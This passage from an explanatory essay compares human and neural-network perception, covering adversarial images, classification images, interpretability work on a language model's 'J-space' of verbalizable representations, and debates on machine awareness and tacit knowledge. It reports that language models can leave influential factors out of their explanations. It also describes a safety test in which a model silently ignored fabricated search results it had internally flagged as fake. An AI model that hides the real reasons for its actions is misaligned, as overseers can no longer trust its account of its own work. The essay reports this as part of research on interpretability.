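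The experiment recorded only people's choices, so it doesn't show that they were unaware of the cue. Some may have noticed a faint furry texture and deliberately based their choice on it.

A network can share a bias with people without being built like the human visual system. In another experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network, a design inspired by the visual system, with those from an attention-based network. Participants chose the attention network's images as more like the target class at rates 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. Its perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same complex statistical patterns in natural images.

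Earlier studies disagreed about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could reliably predict how networks would label misleading images, including ones that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, made easier by a short list of possible answers. When its experiments controlled for these and other details of the design, agreement fell to near chance. This criticism applies less to the later experiment, where both versions came from the same photograph and the question changed between blocks.

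### Backgrounds and scenes

Background scenery influences both people and networks because it usually helps to predict the object. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Kai Xiao and colleagues separated objects from their backgrounds in ordinary photographs and recombined them. Image classifiers did much better than chance from the background alone. When the researchers chose the most misleading backgrounds, the classifiers got up to 87.5% of images wrong even though they had classified the objects correctly. More accurate classifiers tended to rely less on the background.

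Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter (2004) found a related effect in people, who saw each photograph for less than a tenth of a second. Participants named an object more accurately in a fitting setting, such as a priest in a church, than in an odd one, such as a priest on a football field. The setting could have helped them name the object without helping them see it. Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson had argued in 1998 that people in such experiments may use the scene to guess the object, and they found no advantage for fitting scenes once they controlled for guessing.

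A standard classifier has no separation between seeing and guessing, because object and background both feed into the same class scores. The likeness to people is therefore best supported for outcomes. Comparing the size of the effects would require giving people and networks the same images and task. People with enough time have no trouble recognising a priest on a football field.

### Recovering a person's cues with random noise

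Psychologists can find out which parts of an image a person uses without asking for an explanation. They add fresh random noise $n$ to an image on every trial and record whether the person answers yes or no to a question such as "Is there a face?" The classification image is the difference between the average noise for the two answers:

$$C = \mathbb{E}[n \mid \text{yes}] - \mathbb{E}[n \mid \text{no}]$$

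Suppose a person in effect computes a weighted sum of the pixels and says yes when it exceeds a cut-off. If the noise is normally distributed, independent between pixels and equally strong everywhere, then the classification image $C$ is proportional to the weights. Noise that brightens a pixel with a positive weight makes a yes more likely, so that pixel is brighter on average in the yes trials. In 2003, Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns told observers that some images of pure noise contained a letter S. None did, but the classification image looked like an S, which revealed the shape the observers were looking for.

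A classification image is made by adding random noise to a stimulus and averaging the noise separately for each of the observer's responses. This is like changing a network's inputs at random and comparing the outputs, and it can miss influences for the same reason as attribution. Suppose an observer calls a texture smooth whenever the noise values at two neighbouring pixels, each +1 or −1, are equal. On "smooth" trials, both values are +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so each averages zero. Each also averages zero on the remaining trials. The classification image is therefore blank at both pixels, although together they completely determine the answer. Averaging the product of the two values would reveal the cue, since the product is +1 on every "smooth" trial and −1 on every other.

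Random perturbation is much easier with a network than with a person. People tire, learn and give inconsistent answers over thousands of trials, while a researcher can run a network repeatedly from the same state.

### Self-report and outside observation

A shopper who denies that the position of the stockings mattered is misdescribing their own choice. A failed probe means that a researcher didn't find something in a network, even though they can copy and alter its every activation, so it isn't evidence of anything like unawareness in the network. A probe is more like a brain scan than a self-report, because a scan can also pick up information that a person doesn't report. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a scanning study by Han and colleagues in which the early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise.

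Like the shopper, a language model can leave an influential factor out of its own explanation, as happens with unverbalized biases. The model may have had no access to the factor in a form it could report, or it may have had access and not mentioned it. Telling these cases apart requires a way to identify what the model can report.

### Verbalizable representations

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for activity that a model could put into words. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once.

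Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the final activations at the same or a later token $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the first affects the second, and averaged the result over token positions and a thousand varied prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

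Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's last step, which turns final activations into scores for words, gives one direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model is generally ready to output, rather than what affects its output on one particular prompt. This tool is called the Jacobian lens, and "J-space" refers to the patterns of activity that combine a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

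The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations but disproportionately affects what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's usual pattern of activity for each concept into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders.

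They rescaled both parts to the same size for this test. The remainder is normally nearly four times as large as the J-space part, so the test overstates how much their effects differ at their natural sizes. However, when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space, the remainder had no effect.

These directions affect the model's unspoken reasoning as well as its reports. The effect on reasoning is more surprising, since the lens selects the directions for their effect on words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. "Spider" appears in the J-space although it isn't in the prompt or the answer, and replacing it there with "ant" changes the answer to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts of this kind.

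### Influences outside the J-space

Much of what Sonnet 4.5 does with a text doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that didn't name the language they were written in, and passages broken into lines of similar length. They then changed the language or line length recorded in the J-space while the model did different tasks.

| Task | Language or length in the J-space? | Does changing it affect the answer? |
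|---|---|---|
| Name the language | yes | yes |
| Name a famous author in that language | yes | yes |
| Continue the passage | yes | rarely |
| Detect a switch to another language | yes | rarely |
| State the length of a line | yes | yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | yes | yes |
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | almost never | no |

In one example, replacing Spanish with French changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. The lens had therefore detected information that had little effect on that task. By contrast, line length determined where the model broke the line, but the lens detected it only when a question required the number.

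Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues asked for the next word, the model chose an adjective where the sentence needed one, but "adjective" didn't appear in the J-space. It did appear when they asked for the part of speech. In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while judgements of grammar and sentiment barely changed.

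Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-length result to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can point to things they say they don't see. The comparison is imperfect because these patients still say they don't see the things when asked directly, whereas the model gives the right length when asked. In this respect line length is more like a marginal clue, although the model answers in a separate run with a different prompt, so its answer doesn't draw on the run in which it broke the line.

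The lens may also miss concepts that the model could report. It gives a direction only to single tokens, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction planted in a text) appears as two separate words, and some ideas may not appear clearly at all. The paper proposes an extension for longer phrases. The lens also finds almost nothing interpretable in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the lens or the model is responsible.

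A model doesn't always state content that is "verbalizable". In one safety test, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. "Fake", "injection" and "fraud" appeared in the J-space, but the model ignored the results in its reply without explanation. Gurnee and colleagues infer that it ignored the results because it had recognised them as fake. That is plausible, but they don't describe an intervention that would test it in this case.

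### What the J-space shows about awareness

Gurnee and colleagues study access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Some theorists think the two questions are closely connected. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defend a version of workspace theory in which being conscious of something simply means that it has entered the workspace. They therefore call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology would draw no conclusion about experience from the finding.

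Even by the standards of workspace theory, networks match the brain only partly. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way called ignition. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by blending the input codes for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other. This is similar to ignition, but it doesn't establish that unrelated contents compete, as the theory also predicts.

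The capacity of the J-space is harder to compare with human working memory, which holds about three or four items. About 25 directions are active at a time, but many correspond to related words for the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the relevant layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and colleagues consider this evidence of limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. They also note that the model lacks a body and lasting memories of its own past, and largely lacks the feedback loops that sustain the brain's workspace.

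When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space, the model described its own processing in flatter, more mechanical language. The same happened when it described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space evidently helps the model write about experience in general, so the change isn't evidence that the model lost an experience of its own.

### Tacit knowledge in networks

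Philosophers disagree about whether influences like line length amount to tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Under this definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it doesn't store the rule explicitly but has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour the rule describes.

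This requires more than behaving as if one followed the rule. A network that separates cats from dogs might fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", and its answers on ordinary pictures wouldn't show which rule it uses. Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. A single internal change altered several related answers, as expected if they had a common cause. Budding considers this evidence preliminary and acknowledges that some philosophers wouldn't call such a structure knowledge, because the system may lack the concepts needed to state the rule.

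Budding also distinguishes tacit rules that are hard to find without special tools from those that cannot be described in meaningful terms even in principle. Most of the misses discussed so far are of the first kind. Blur and disc ownership, for example, were easy to describe once somebody thought of them.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, claims that rules people can read cannot fully describe the most valuable abilities of language models. If such rules could describe everything a model does, they would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules drawn from interviews with experts. Expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist.

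The failure of the rules that people wrote doesn't show that every possible set of readable rules would fail. A model's weights and operations already form a complete set of rules, so the dispute is about how readable a description could be. Mathematics routinely describes variables that continuously affect one another, which Cheng says if-then rules can't capture. Cheng's example is a butcher whose best wrist angle depends on how deep the blade already is. The smoothness detector $1 - |a - b|$ is a small mathematical example, since the effect of each pixel depends on the other. Even if nobody could describe a whole model, particular influences might still be detectable, and Cheng accepts that researchers can find local causes.

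Polanyi's own account gives a different reason to doubt that networks have tacit knowledge, because it treats tacit knowing as something that a person with a body does. On a strict reading, a network has none, however well it performs, because there is no person to attend from the clues to the whole.

In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) starts from the same account but is more sympathetic to machines. Cars now drive themselves, although the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers would never drive them, because driving relies on bodily skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. Lowney thinks neural networks imitate the structure of tacit knowing. They combine many inputs, none of which means much alone, into a meaningful output, and their hidden layers are hard to spell out, much like the clues behind a skill.

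The second parallel is weaker than it looks. The person who relies on Polanyi's clues finds them hard to specify, partly because attending to them changes what they do. Hidden layers are hard to interpret for outside observers, who can inspect and rerun them as often as they like without changing how they work.
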